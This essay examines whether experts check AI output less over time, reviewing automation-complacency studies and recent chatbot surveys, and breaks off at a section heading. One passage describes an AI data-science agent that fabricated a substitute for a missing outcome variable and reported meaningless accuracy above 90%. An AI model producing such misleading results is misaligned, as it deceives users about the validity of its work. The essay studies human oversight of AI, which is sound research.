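# Does expertise protect against over-reliance on AI output? The decline of checking in experts and novices

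## What verification decay is and which kinds of expertise matter

Verification decay is a fall in how often, or how thoroughly, a person checks an AI system's output as they repeatedly use the same kind of output. Checking, or verification, means testing the output against something else before using it, such as a reference work or what the person already knows. The worry is that users whose checks keep finding no errors have less and less reason to check, and so miss the occasional wrong answer. It is much less clear whether people who know the subject matter avoid this.

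Suppose a pharmacist and a layperson each read 60 chatbot answers about drug interactions, in which one medicine changes the effect or danger of another. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, older chatbots answered 83% to 86% of 240 hospital-pharmacy exam questions correctly. At 85% accuracy, nine of the 60 answers would be wrong. Either reader can check an answer in an interaction database. Pharmacists already make similar checks on ordinary prescriptions, though not uniformly. In *Evaluation of community pharmacists' knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management*, 52.0% of the 356 community pharmacists said they always check for interactions before dispensing.

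Now count the checks in blocks of ten answers and plot the share that each reader checks. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the pharmacist checks all ten answers in the first block, then nine, eight, seven, six and five. The layperson checks four in every block. Two numbers describe each line, a starting level *a* and a slope *b*:

share checked in block *k* = *a* + *b*(*k* − 1)

Verification decay is a negative *b*. For the pharmacist, *a* is 100% and *b* is −10 percentage points per block. For the layperson, *a* is 40% and *b* is zero.

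Describing how someone checks answers takes two numbers, the level of checking and its slope over time. The pharmacist checks 45 answers and the layperson 24, so if the errors are spread evenly, the pharmacist leaves about two wrong answers unchecked and the layperson about five. The pharmacist checks more in every block, but only the pharmacist shows decay. If both lines continued, they would meet in the seventh block, and from the eighth onwards the pharmacist would check less than the layperson. Expertise can therefore raise the level of checking without preventing its decline. Real curves are unlikely to be straight, so a slope is an average over some period, and anyone who quotes it needs to state the period. The layperson's checking rate is poor but shows zero decay, meaning that it stays level within a margin the researcher fixes in advance.

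A count of checks does not capture decay in their depth. The pharmacist may read the whole entry in the first block but only glance at a severity rating in the sixth, and the plot would not show the change. The count also misses comparisons with memory, which leave no trace. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the general point about chat logs, which record what users type next but largely omit their private beliefs and later decisions. Studies that count only visible checks probably undercount experts' checks more than novices', since experts have more knowledge to check against.

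"Verification decay" is a descriptive label for a decline in checking over time, not an established technical term. The older literature on automation, much of it about aircraft and process control, uses two related terms. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less than its actual reliability warrants, and automation bias is using an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that both occur in experts as well as novices. Neither term implies that checking has declined, since a person can be complacent from the first answer. Checking can also decline without complacency, as when a pharmacist begins by checking everything and ends by checking half, if half is roughly what the system's record and the stakes call for.

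### What decay is easily confused with

Verification decay is most often confused with a low but constant rate of checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were deliberately wrong, and used a browser extension to log the pages that participants opened. Some participants checked regardless of the question, while others never did. People who never check are exposed to every error the chatbot makes, but their checking has not declined. Similarly, a survey that measures checking at one moment can't show whether it is declining. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of respondents say that they cross-check AI output against external sources, but that rate could be rising, falling or constant.

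Tiredness is harder to rule out, because within a single sitting it would bend the pharmacist's line in the same way. Descriptions of complacency sometimes mix the two. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. An experimenter can separate the two by spreading the 60 answers over six mornings. Tiredness should lift overnight, but a habit of not checking should still be there at the start of the next session.

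Long use of AI may also weaken the skill that checking needs. Someone might open the database as often as ever but understand less of it, so that the checking rate stays level while the number of errors caught falls. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, point to earlier experiments in which some people followed a wrong recommendation after looking at all the information that would have exposed it, known as "looking but not seeing". To detect this, an experimenter has to plant errors in the output ("seeded errors") and record both whether the person checked and whether the check succeeded. Asking people how well they can check is no substitute for either record. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that participants' confidence in verifying complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1% over three survey waves, but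 that drop doesn't show whether they became worse at verifying.

Verification decay can also be confused with a rise in trust. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the act of using its output. Much research on automation has assumed that people who trust a system more check it less. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, tested this with a survey of 153 chatbot users, mostly students and mostly daily users. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether they generally trust the chatbot's answers and whether they double-check its information before acting on it. About two thirds (67.3%) agreed that they double-check, and 36.6% agreed that they trust the answers. The correlation between the two ratings was .01 (95% CI −.15 to +.17). One respondent wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but always checked the response anyway.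 Pyae interprets this kind of checking as a routine, closer to proofreading than to suspicion.

The null result is somewhat less conclusive than it looks, because each rating is a single self-reported item and noisy measurement tends to pull correlations towards zero. When Pyae removed five respondents who had given the same answer to every item, the correlation moved to −.12, with an interval from −.28 to +.04. This is still not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a modest inverse relation. Other studies do find a link. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who reported more trust in the AI also accepted more of its answers (r = .57), although a person can check an answer before accepting it. Yazan and colleagues, who logged behaviour, concluded that the decision to check depends mainly on prior attitudes such as trust in chatbots.

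A person can trust a system and still check it, so a trust questionnaire cannot establish how often people check. People can also distrust a system and rely on it anyway. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought poorly of AI's mathematics but used it regardless, one of them because it was the only option at two in the morning. A one-time survey, however well designed, can only compare different people. Verification decay is a change within a person, so such a survey cannot show whether a pharmacist checks less as their own trust grows.

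### Domain expertise, tool experience and AI-literacy training

"Expert" can mean at least three things in this field. Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject matter of the output, such as a pharmacist's knowledge of drug interactions. Tool experience is time spent using the AI system, whatever the subject. AI-literacy training is instruction in how such systems work and where they fail. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) adopts Long and Magerko's definition of AI literacy as the competencies to understand AI, evaluate it critically and work with it effectively.

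Domain expertise, tool experience and training need not affect checking in the same way. Domain expertise should make checking easier and more likely to find the error. Tool experience exposes people to a long run of right answers, so it may well cause the decay. Training gives people a warning, but they may not still act on it after fifty correct answers.

A person can have a lot of one kind of expertise and little of another. A pharmacist with thirty years of experience may be new to chatbots, while a history student who uses one every day may not know that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone who takes warfarin. The 120 participants in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues were in the last two years of a medical degree and would typically have had training in safe prescribing, but only 5.8% reported any training in electronic prescribing systems. Among Pyae's respondents,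 67.3% used chatbots daily, yet 26.8% rated themselves beginners, so time with a tool does not guarantee that a person feels skilled at using it.

A person can also be strong in two of the three kinds of expertise and still be misled by AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was 14.0 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than that of the physicians who received error-free suggestions. Medical knowledge and AI training together did not prevent this drop, and how much they reduced it is unknown because the trial included no untrained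 physicians or laypeople.

Few studies measure the kinds of expertise separately. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) did so by asking 20 professionals about their domain skill, AI-use skill, tool experience and trust, then giving them all the same data-science task and AI agent. The task was to predict which employees would leave a company, from a dataset that did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up a substitute for the missing record from the same variables it then used for prediction, so its reported accuracy of above 90% was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submitted notebooks contained this flaw. People with more data-science expertise more often broke the task into parts and reviewed the output critically, while novices more often reviewed it superficially. The sample is small, and the paper presents its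 findings as hypotheses. Because participants spent only 30 minutes on one task, the study also provides evidence about how much people check but very little about how their checking changes over time.

Two problems complicate comparisons between experts and novices. First, some studies classify people by how expert they feel. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for example, uses "experts" for users with high perceived expertise and does not assume that they hold credentials, so a confident amateur would count. Second, experiments can miss a decline in checking that happened before they began. A pharmacist who has used the same chatbot for a year may enter an experiment already checking only five answers in ten and stay at that rate throughout.

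### The errors that checking is meant to prevent

A commission error is following a system recommendation that is wrong, such as acting on a chatbot's false claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a reader might ask a chatbot for all the interactions in a patient's list of medicines and not notice that the answer leaves one out. The two errors call for different checks, because a reader can look up a doubtful statement, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look up a missing one.

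Lyell and colleagues measured both in students who prescribed from short patient histories on a simulated system. Each history contained one genuine prescribing error, and the system's alerts were sometimes right, sometimes wrong and sometimes switched off. The students had instructions to always double-check the alerts against a standard drug reference built into the system. They missed the genuine error in 49.1% of scenarios with alerts switched off, and in 77.8% when alerts were on but failed to flag it. They withheld a safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios when a false alert flagged it, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts.

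*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of over-reliance, the broader term, as adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when one should not. For questions about checking, a narrower definition works better, which is acting on a wrong output when a check worth the effort would have found the error. Without that condition, a reader who sensibly skips a twenty-minute search to confirm a trivial fact counts as over-reliant whenever the fact turns out to be false. People do consider whether a check is worthwhile. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described deciding whether to check based on the consequences of a wrong answer.

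Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting correct output, and experts are prone to it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, novices tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong, while experts occasionally rejected correct suggestions. An expert who accepts few wrong answers may therefore accept few answers of any kind. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) observes that nearly every study in its field measures reliance, while verification often goes unmeasured. Much of the evidence about experts shows only what they accepted, so one has to infer whether they checked.

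### Three views and where they part

One view is that expertise protects against over-reliance, because people who know the subject can spot a suspicious answer and test it easily, so they go on checking after a novice would have stopped. Another is that experts grow complacent too, because the decline in checking comes from a long run of right answers and from limits of attention that subject knowledge does not remove. A third view is that it is reasonable for both experts and novices to check less once a system has a good record and a further check would be more trouble than the errors it would prevent.

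The dispute between protection and complacency is over two factual questions, one for each number in the pharmacist's plot. The first is whether experts let fewer wrong answers through at a given moment, and the second is whether their checking declines more slowly than that of novices who face the same answers. The answer could be yes to the first and no to the second. Those who defend checking less can accept almost any answer to either question, because they dispute whether a decline in checking is a fault. They care about how often the system errs, how much harm an error does, and which checks people drop. A pharmacist who now checks half the answers but still looks up every one about warfarin is much better placed than one who drops checks at random, even though their plots could be identical.

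## The case that expertise protects

Expertise might protect against over-reliance through four mechanisms. Experts recognise some errors without looking for them, need less effort to look things up, and trust their own judgment enough to contradict the system. Catching errors also reminds them to keep checking. A person could have any of these without the others. For instance, a nervous junior pharmacist may see at once that an answer is wrong and still defer to the chatbot. In the pharmacist's plot, easier checks and self-trust would mainly raise the starting level, while recognition and reminders, if they work, are reasons to expect little decline.

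### Recognising an error without searching for it

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies decide what to do when they have no time to list their options. The commanders usually thought of only one course of action, not the two that the researchers had expected them to compare. They had learned patterns from more than a decade of real and imagined fires, and recognizing one of these in the current fire suggested what to do. They then imagined carrying out the action to see whether it would work, adjusted it if it had a flaw, and turned to another option only if they found no easy adjustment. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

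Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, discuss this work alongside similar findings. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, and Klein came from the opposite camp. Yet both accept Herbert Simon's account, in which intuition is simply recognition. A cue gives the expert access to something in memory, which supplies the answer. A nurse who sees that an infant is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

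On this view, a pharmacist who reads in an AI answer that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin will stop because the claim looks wrong, without having to decide to check it. A layperson has no stored pattern for the claim to violate. A long run of right answers presumably makes people less likely to decide to check, but recognition does not depend on that decision. A pharmacist who no longer opens the interaction database might therefore still catch the warfarin error in the sixtieth answer, provided they are still reading the answers properly.

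According to Kahneman and Klein, this kind of skill requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler connect the two conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, arguing that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

Some fields, such as stock picking and long-term political forecasting, fail the test outright. Any public information that predicted a share's performance would already be in its price. On political forecasting, Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers,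 court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Those who did well included astronomers, test pilots, accountants, chess masters and livestock judges. So a recruiter with twenty years' experience may have little ability to recognise when an AI system has ranked job candidates badly.

People in the same profession can also be expert at some of their tasks and not at others, which is why nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. On their account, one would have to ask separately for each task whether experts recognise AI errors. Even the pharmacist is a mixed case. Drug interactions are fairly regular, but a pharmacist may seldom hear what happened to a customer after the sale, and so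 may have learned the patterns more from study than from outcomes.

Recognition catches claims that clash with a familiar pattern, but a chatbot's mistakes often don't. A wrong dose that falls within the usual range, for example, looks normal. Recognition therefore works on errors that sound plausible to a layperson but odd to a pharmacist, and the share of such errors will vary by system and field. Kahneman and Klein say that real experts are good at noticing when a situation is anomalous, but that people in general, including experts, are bad at telling their own correct intuitions from faulty ones. A pharmacist's feeling that an answer is right is therefore weak evidence that it is, and noticing nothing wrong is no substitute for checking.

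### Checks that cost experts less

To catch errors they don't recognize on sight, people have to look something up. The pharmacist knows which database to open, which entry matters and what its severity rating means in practice. A layperson might spend twenty minutes on the same question without finding the answer. If people drop checks that seem more trouble than they are worth, which is the premise of the case for checking less, people who can check easily should drop fewer of them.

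Some evidence supports at least the premise that AI output is hard to check without knowledge of the subject. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, which yielded 936 usable examples. Fifty-eight participants mentioned difficulty inspecting the AI's output, and one of the reasons was a lack of domain knowledge. One participant said that in translation and mathematics, for example, someone who doesn't know the topic can hardly tell whether the answer is correct.

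*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* would offer stronger support if it had better evidence for its claim that most failures to verify are due to missing expertise and domain knowledge. Its 192 participants, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, answered mostly open-ended questions about ChatGPT. Of those who used such systems, 38% said that they always verify the output, 51% that they verify it selectively and 11% that they never do. Only 3% of participants, or five or six people, explained why they did not verify, and the two quoted in the paper did not refer to their knowledge of the subject. One had thought that ChatGPT was reputable, and the other trusted that its information came from valid Google sources. AI-literacy training is supposed to correct such misunderstandings of the tool, and even an experienced pharmacist could have them.

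Another participant in the same study reported being more likely to look up an answer the less they could judge it from their own knowledge. Someone who does this will consult outside sources less as they become more expert, which runs against the protective view. This need not be careless, since memory is usually the easiest thing to check an answer against. Easy checks can therefore raise or lower the visible checking rate, because an expert may open the database more often when doing so is easy, or less often when memory is enough.

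Lee and colleagues also report figures that seem to contradict the claim that checking takes experts less effort. They asked people how much effort various kinds of thinking took with AI compared with doing the task without it, on a scale from much less to much more. People who were more confident that they could do the task themselves reported relatively more effort in evaluating the output (0.10 of a scale point for each extra point of self-confidence). The researchers tentatively suggest that confident people engage more actively with the AI's output.

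However, the question measured total effort, which depends on how many checks a person makes as well as how hard each one is. A worker who makes ten easy checks may report more effort than one who makes a single difficult check and gives up. Respondents also rated their effort relative to working unaided. Someone who finds the task easy has a low baseline, so any evaluation of AI output may feel like extra work. The result is a reason to doubt that experts find supervising AI effortless, but it doesn't show whether each check takes them less effort than it takes novices. Settling that would require something like timing experts and novices as they check the same answers.

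People may skip even a check that takes a few seconds. Kahneman and Klein recall a puzzle about the price of a ball. Bought together with a bat, it comes to $1.10, and the bat is a dollar dearer. Most people first think of ten cents, but then the bat would be $1.10 and the total $1.20. The right answer is five cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities. Most of them could surely have done the addition, but nothing prompted them to. This is a reason for the case that expertise protects to rest less on how much effort a check takes and more on what prompts an expert to start one.

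### The confidence to contradict the system

A reader who notices an apparent error in a chatbot's answer has to decide whether they or the chatbot is more likely to be mistaken. People who doubt their own competence will often side with the chatbot. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants said they doubted their ability to check grammar or compose a legal letter, so they accepted the AI's version by default. Experts have better grounds for trusting their own judgment over the chatbot's.

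The main results of the survey fit this picture. Participants said they had done some critical thinking in 555 of the 936 task examples (59%). They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. The researchers then estimated how each rating was related to the odds of reporting critical thinking, holding the other factors constant.

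| One point more confidence in ... | Coefficient (log odds) | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| one's own ability to do the task | +0.26 | about 30% higher |
| one's ability to evaluate the output | +0.31 | about 36% higher |
| the AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | about half |

The effects run in the direction the protective view predicts, but it would take more than two and a half extra points of self-confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, to offset one extra point of confidence in the AI. Months of correct answers could plausibly raise an expert's confidence in the AI, although the survey could not observe this. If they do, the advantage of self-confidence might not last long.

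These coefficients are limited evidence about whether experts check AI output. The survey's definition of "critical thinking" included setting goals and rewriting prompts as well as verification, although 114 of the 319 participants described checking output against outside sources. The survey also measured self-confidence rather than expertise, and Lee and colleagues warn that people may misjudge their own skill. Most importantly, each person answered only once, so the coefficients relate to how much people checked, not to how their checking changed over time.

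Experts may also have reasons to check that have little to do with what they know. One pharmacist in the survey wrote professional-development documents with ChatGPT and double-checked them because they were going for review and a mistake might get her suspended. In all, 116 participants gave avoiding bad consequences as a reason for thinking critically. Professionals tend to have more to lose from an error, in reputation or in the right to practise. If that is why they check, a retired pharmacist with the same knowledge might check much less, and the protection would come from having more to lose rather than from expertise.

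O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) tested part of the mechanism more directly in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, because they recorded experience as well as confidence. They analysed 527 accounts from a survey, run in July and August 2025, of researchers who write code, most of them at US universities. Each respondent described one recent task, how they had used an AI tool for it and how they had decided the result was acceptable. The respondents also answered the same three confidence questions, reworded for programming.

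The confidence results are consistent with the view that expertise protects against over-reliance. Researchers with more years of programming were more confident that they could do the task alone (r = .28), but confidence in the AI tool was unrelated to experience (r = −.01). On the fitted line, only those with more than about four years of programming trusted themselves more than the tool.

Self-trust rose with experience, but the checking people described in their written accounts hardly varied. The number of different strategies they mentioned was unrelated to their years of programming (r = −.03), and none of the five most common strategies was reliably more common among the experienced. Of the accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 19.4% reading it, and 2.8% automated tests.

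Someone who thinks expertise protects can reply that the measure is too coarse. "I ran it" might mean glancing for error messages or comparing every column of the output with what the researcher had expected, and experienced programmers may do more of the careful kind. That is possible, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that people probably left out some of their checks. Programming experience is also only part of the relevant expertise. A biologist who is new to Python may be the best person to see that a result makes no biological sense, and 11.1% of the accounts did mention domain knowledge or intuition as a way of judging the output. But researchers' confidence in their evaluation correlated with their confidence in the tool (r = .33) and in themselves (r = .30), and not reliably with the strategies they reported. An expert's assurance that they would notice a mistake is therefore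 weak evidence of how they looked for one.

The developers in an experiment by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, come closer to the ideal expert. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in software repositories where they had worked for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. Three quarters of the developers reported reading every line of AI-generated code, and the group accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

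It is hard to tell how much of that comes from expertise. The experiment had no novices, and developers accept few suggestions when the suggestions are poor, so the low rate may reflect the tools of early 2025 as much as the people who used them. The figure for reading every line is also self-reported. METR tried to repeat the experiment later in 2025, and reported in February 2026 that some developers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. That update focused on speed rather than reviewing, so it does not show whether the habit of reading every line lasted as the tools improved.

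Self-trust also protects experts only on tasks they are good at. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who carry confidence from tasks they have mastered into tasks they haven't, such as financial analysts who can judge a firm's prospects and therefore think they can tell whether its shares are underpriced. Weather forecasters and engineers seem less prone to this and tend to refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly when they are wrong. Misplaced confidence also leads people to reject correct output. Experiments that give experts and novices the same wrong advice test self-trust better than surveys do, since they show whether people follow the system or their own judgment when the system is wrong.

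### Caught errors as reminders

Suppose, as before, that the chatbot is wrong in nine answers out of 60. Given the same answers, the pharmacist notices eight of the errors and the layperson notices two (these figures are invented). The pharmacist then notices an error every seven or eight answers, while the layperson notices one every 30, so the system appears to the layperson to be right 97% of the time. If people adjust their checking to the errors they have seen, the layperson's checking should fall faster. This is the only one of the four mechanisms that directly predicts how the slopes of experts and novices will differ.

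*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* includes two participants who appear to have lost trust only when the survey itself showed them an example of a false answer. One of them then felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. People who miss errors would be expected to react like this, because nothing had reminded them until then that AI could be wrong. However, 49% of participants said that experiencing false answers had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. The researchers did not compare experts with novices, and losing trust is not the same as checking more.

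The mechanism also depends on the chatbot making errors. If it improved until it was wrong once in 100 answers, the same sharp-eyed pharmacist would notice an error about once in 110. Recognition develops best in regular environments, where a machine can also be right nearly all the time. Kahneman and Klein observe that algorithms outperform people in highly predictable settings partly because people's attention occasionally lapses. Experts may therefore be best at spotting errors in the fields where the machine makes the fewest, which would give them few reminders to check.

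Experts can also get fewer reminders because of their own behaviour. Some errors come to light only when the pharmacist opens the database. Finding them encourages further checking, but a pharmacist who opens the database less often catches fewer errors and so has less reason to open it. A missed error may not come to light later either. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments with misleading feedback. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He confirmed the hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. Unchecked AI output is a milder case, but a wrong answer looks the same as a right one if nobody tests it or complains about it.

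These surveys contain only scattered remarks on how a person's checking changes over time, so they offer little evidence on whether the loop usually sustains experts' checking or lets it decline. One researcher in O'Brien and colleagues' survey admitted that the longer they worked on a piece of code, and the more complicated it became, the less of it they read and the more they just ran it to see what happened. But a participant in *Calibrated Trust* said they had begun to question answers much more after learning about false ones. Both were recalling their own behaviour, and neither study measured the same person's checking twice.

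## The case that experts grow complacent too

Even an expert such as a pharmacist can recognise a wrong answer only while paying attention to it. People tend to shift their attention from a machine that is usually right to other work that needs it, and those who argue that experts grow complacent too think knowledge of the subject does little to stop this. Most of the supporting evidence comes from aviation, where psychologists were running experiments on the problem by the early 1990s.

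### How attention moves away from a reliable machine

The best-known version of the argument is in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. Suppose the pharmacist uses the chatbot to help answer customers' questions while running a busy counter. After a long run of right answers, the pharmacist expects the next one to be right too. Neglecting a customer causes trouble immediately, whereas neglecting to check the chatbot's answers usually causes none, so the pharmacist attends to the customers and misses the chatbot's next error.

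A pharmacist who skips a check usually sees no harm from it. The customer takes ibuprofen with warfarin and doesn't bleed, or bleeds and goes to a hospital that never contacts the pharmacy. The pharmacist has saved a minute and has no reason to regret it, so the habit of skipping checks gets a little stronger. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, says AI users in this position "don't ever get to the ground truth," so they have no reason to question the tool (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, Scientific American, 2026).

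Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Because the account depends on this competition, a pharmacist in an empty shop should be much less prone to complacency than a busy one, even after the same run of right answers.

Knowing about drug interactions changes very little of this. It does not make the chatbot less reliable or the shop less busy, and it does not tell the pharmacist that a customer bled three days later. A professional may even have more competing work than a layperson who asks a single question at home. Knowledge helps only with the part of the answer that the pharmacist takes in.

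However, experts might have more attention to spare. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), point out that experienced people may handle complex tasks efficiently and so find them less mentally demanding. A pharmacist who can run the counter almost without thinking could read the chatbot's answers more closely than a trainee could. But the pharmacist could also use the spare attention to serve more customers, and probably would if they believed the answers were right anyway.

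The account may apply less well to chatbots. Psychologists developed it for instruments that people watch while doing something else, such as a gauge that a pilot can fail to look at. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has to read at least some of the reply. The account therefore seems to fit best where AI works in the background, as prescribing alerts do, or where the output is so long that people skim it.

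### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the experiment that established complacency as measurable. Non-pilots using a simplified flight simulator kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. When the automation failed to deal with an engine malfunction, the participants had to notice and respond. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

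Participants detected 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when its reliability was constant. In another version of the experiment, where monitoring the engines was the only task, people caught failures efficiently whether or not reliability varied. So participants could read the gauges, but they missed most failures when they had other tasks and the automation's reliability was constant.

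The 82% figure gives some support to the view that expertise protects against over-reliance. Variable reliability presumably kept people alert by reminding them that the automation could fail, and the errors that experts catch may do the same for them. The attentional account is compatible with this, but it implies that these reminders will become rare if an expert is too busy to notice the errors.

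A missed failure is also imperfect evidence of complacency. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that it can be rational to look at a reliable system only rarely. Bahner, Manzey and colleagues later measured what people looked up instead of inferring it from the failures they missed.

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to everyday use of reliable technology by having people monitor an automated system that failed only once. Participants with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. Verification decay requires this kind of decline over time. But participants who faced the late failure had also been working longer, so tiredness could have caused some of the decline. The study also did not compare experts with novices, so it does not show whether experts would have declined more slowly.

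### Studies of pilots and air traffic controllers

The most direct comparison is from 1998, when Singh, Molloy and colleagues tested pilots and non-pilots in the same kind of simulation. Both groups showed complacency, but the pilots detected more failures.

Each side of the debate can claim half of that result. It suggests that flying experience raises the level of detection and does not make people immune to complacency. It does not settle whether the pilots were less complacent than the non-pilots, because "both groups were complacent" is compatible with very different sizes of effect. Here are three ways the numbers could have come out, all invented:

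| Group | Failures detected, variable reliability | Failures detected, constant reliability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-pilots | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Pilots, if less affected | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Pilots, if equally affected | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Pilots, if more affected | 95% | 40% | 55 points |

In every version, pilots detect more failures than non-pilots, and both groups show complacency. Only the first version would mean that expertise reduces the harm done by constant reliability. In the last version, pilots' detection falls more than non-pilots' does, but pilots still detect more failures in both conditions.

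A simplified simulation may also give pilots few chances to use what they know, because noticing that a needle has moved out of range takes little knowledge of flying. Judging a chatbot's claim about warfarin takes a lot of knowledge about drugs, so a pharmacist's advantage over a layperson at that task could be larger than a pilot's advantage over a non-pilot at watching gauges.

In 2001 Scott Galster and Parasuraman reported complacency in general-aviation pilots with instrument ratings, which qualified them to fly without seeing the ground. General aviation covers most flying outside the airlines and the military, so these pilots were trained but did not necessarily fly for a living.

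Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers a simulated sector and an automated aid that warned them when two aircraft were going to come too close. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and reported less mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to notice the conflict themselves than when they worked without the aid. Eye tracking showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less.

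The eye-tracking matters because it provides evidence about where controllers look, the middle step in the attentional account, while most studies observe only the final outcome. Controllers can't apply their expertise to an aircraft they haven't looked at. The evidence is still partly correlational, since the experimenters did not control where anyone looked, and a controller who was struggling for some other reason might both look at the radar less and miss the conflict. Because the controllers served as their own comparison, the experiment shows that the aid worsened experts' performance, but not whether it would have worsened novices' performance more.

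### The engine fire

Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues studied automation bias, in which pilots make an error by following automation, rather than lapses in monitoring. In 1992 they reported on crews who faced an ambiguous engine fire warning in a simulator. Crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft were more likely to shut down the wrong engine than crews with a paper checklist. In 1998 Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested commercial pilots of highly automated aircraft with a false fire alert that the other engine instruments did not support, and every pilot shut down the engine.

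Unlike most findings about experts, this one does not need a novice group for comparison. Every pilot made the error, so novices could not have done worse, and the pilots' knowledge gave them no advantage on this alert. But this was a single event, of a kind that pilots learn to treat as an emergency. A pharmacist reading a chatbot's answer can usually take a minute to look something up. The result is strong evidence that expertise can fail completely, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often that happens.

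Some of the pilots later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. The firefighters Gary Klein studied recognised situations by matching them to stored patterns. The pilots may have done the reverse, filling in the missing signs from their stored pattern of an engine fire after the alert suggested one. If so, the knowledge that helps an expert spot an anomaly can also make a false output seem confirmed. These false memories are also a reason for caution about surveys that ask experts to recall how they checked something.

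### What "found in experts" leaves open

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from studies like these that complacency occurs in "both naive and expert participants". Experts are therefore not exempt, but they could still be less complacent than novices, so people who cite this conclusion as evidence that expertise makes no difference are misreading it. The review's own model of complacency allows for such a difference, since it includes personal characteristics as well as those of the situation and the automation.

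The review also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which suggests that more time with a tool will not solve the problem. It found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which is discouraging for AI-literacy courses. These findings are easy to confuse with claims about domain expertise, but neither concerns what someone knows about the subject.

More recent evidence on instructions is slightly more encouraging. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex mathematics. Students warned about sources were significantly more likely to verify the output on that task. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and verification on that task remained low. Some students said they already trusted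 AI at mathematics, and some said they were short of time. Warnings may therefore have the least effect where people trust AI most.

### Making people answer for their checking

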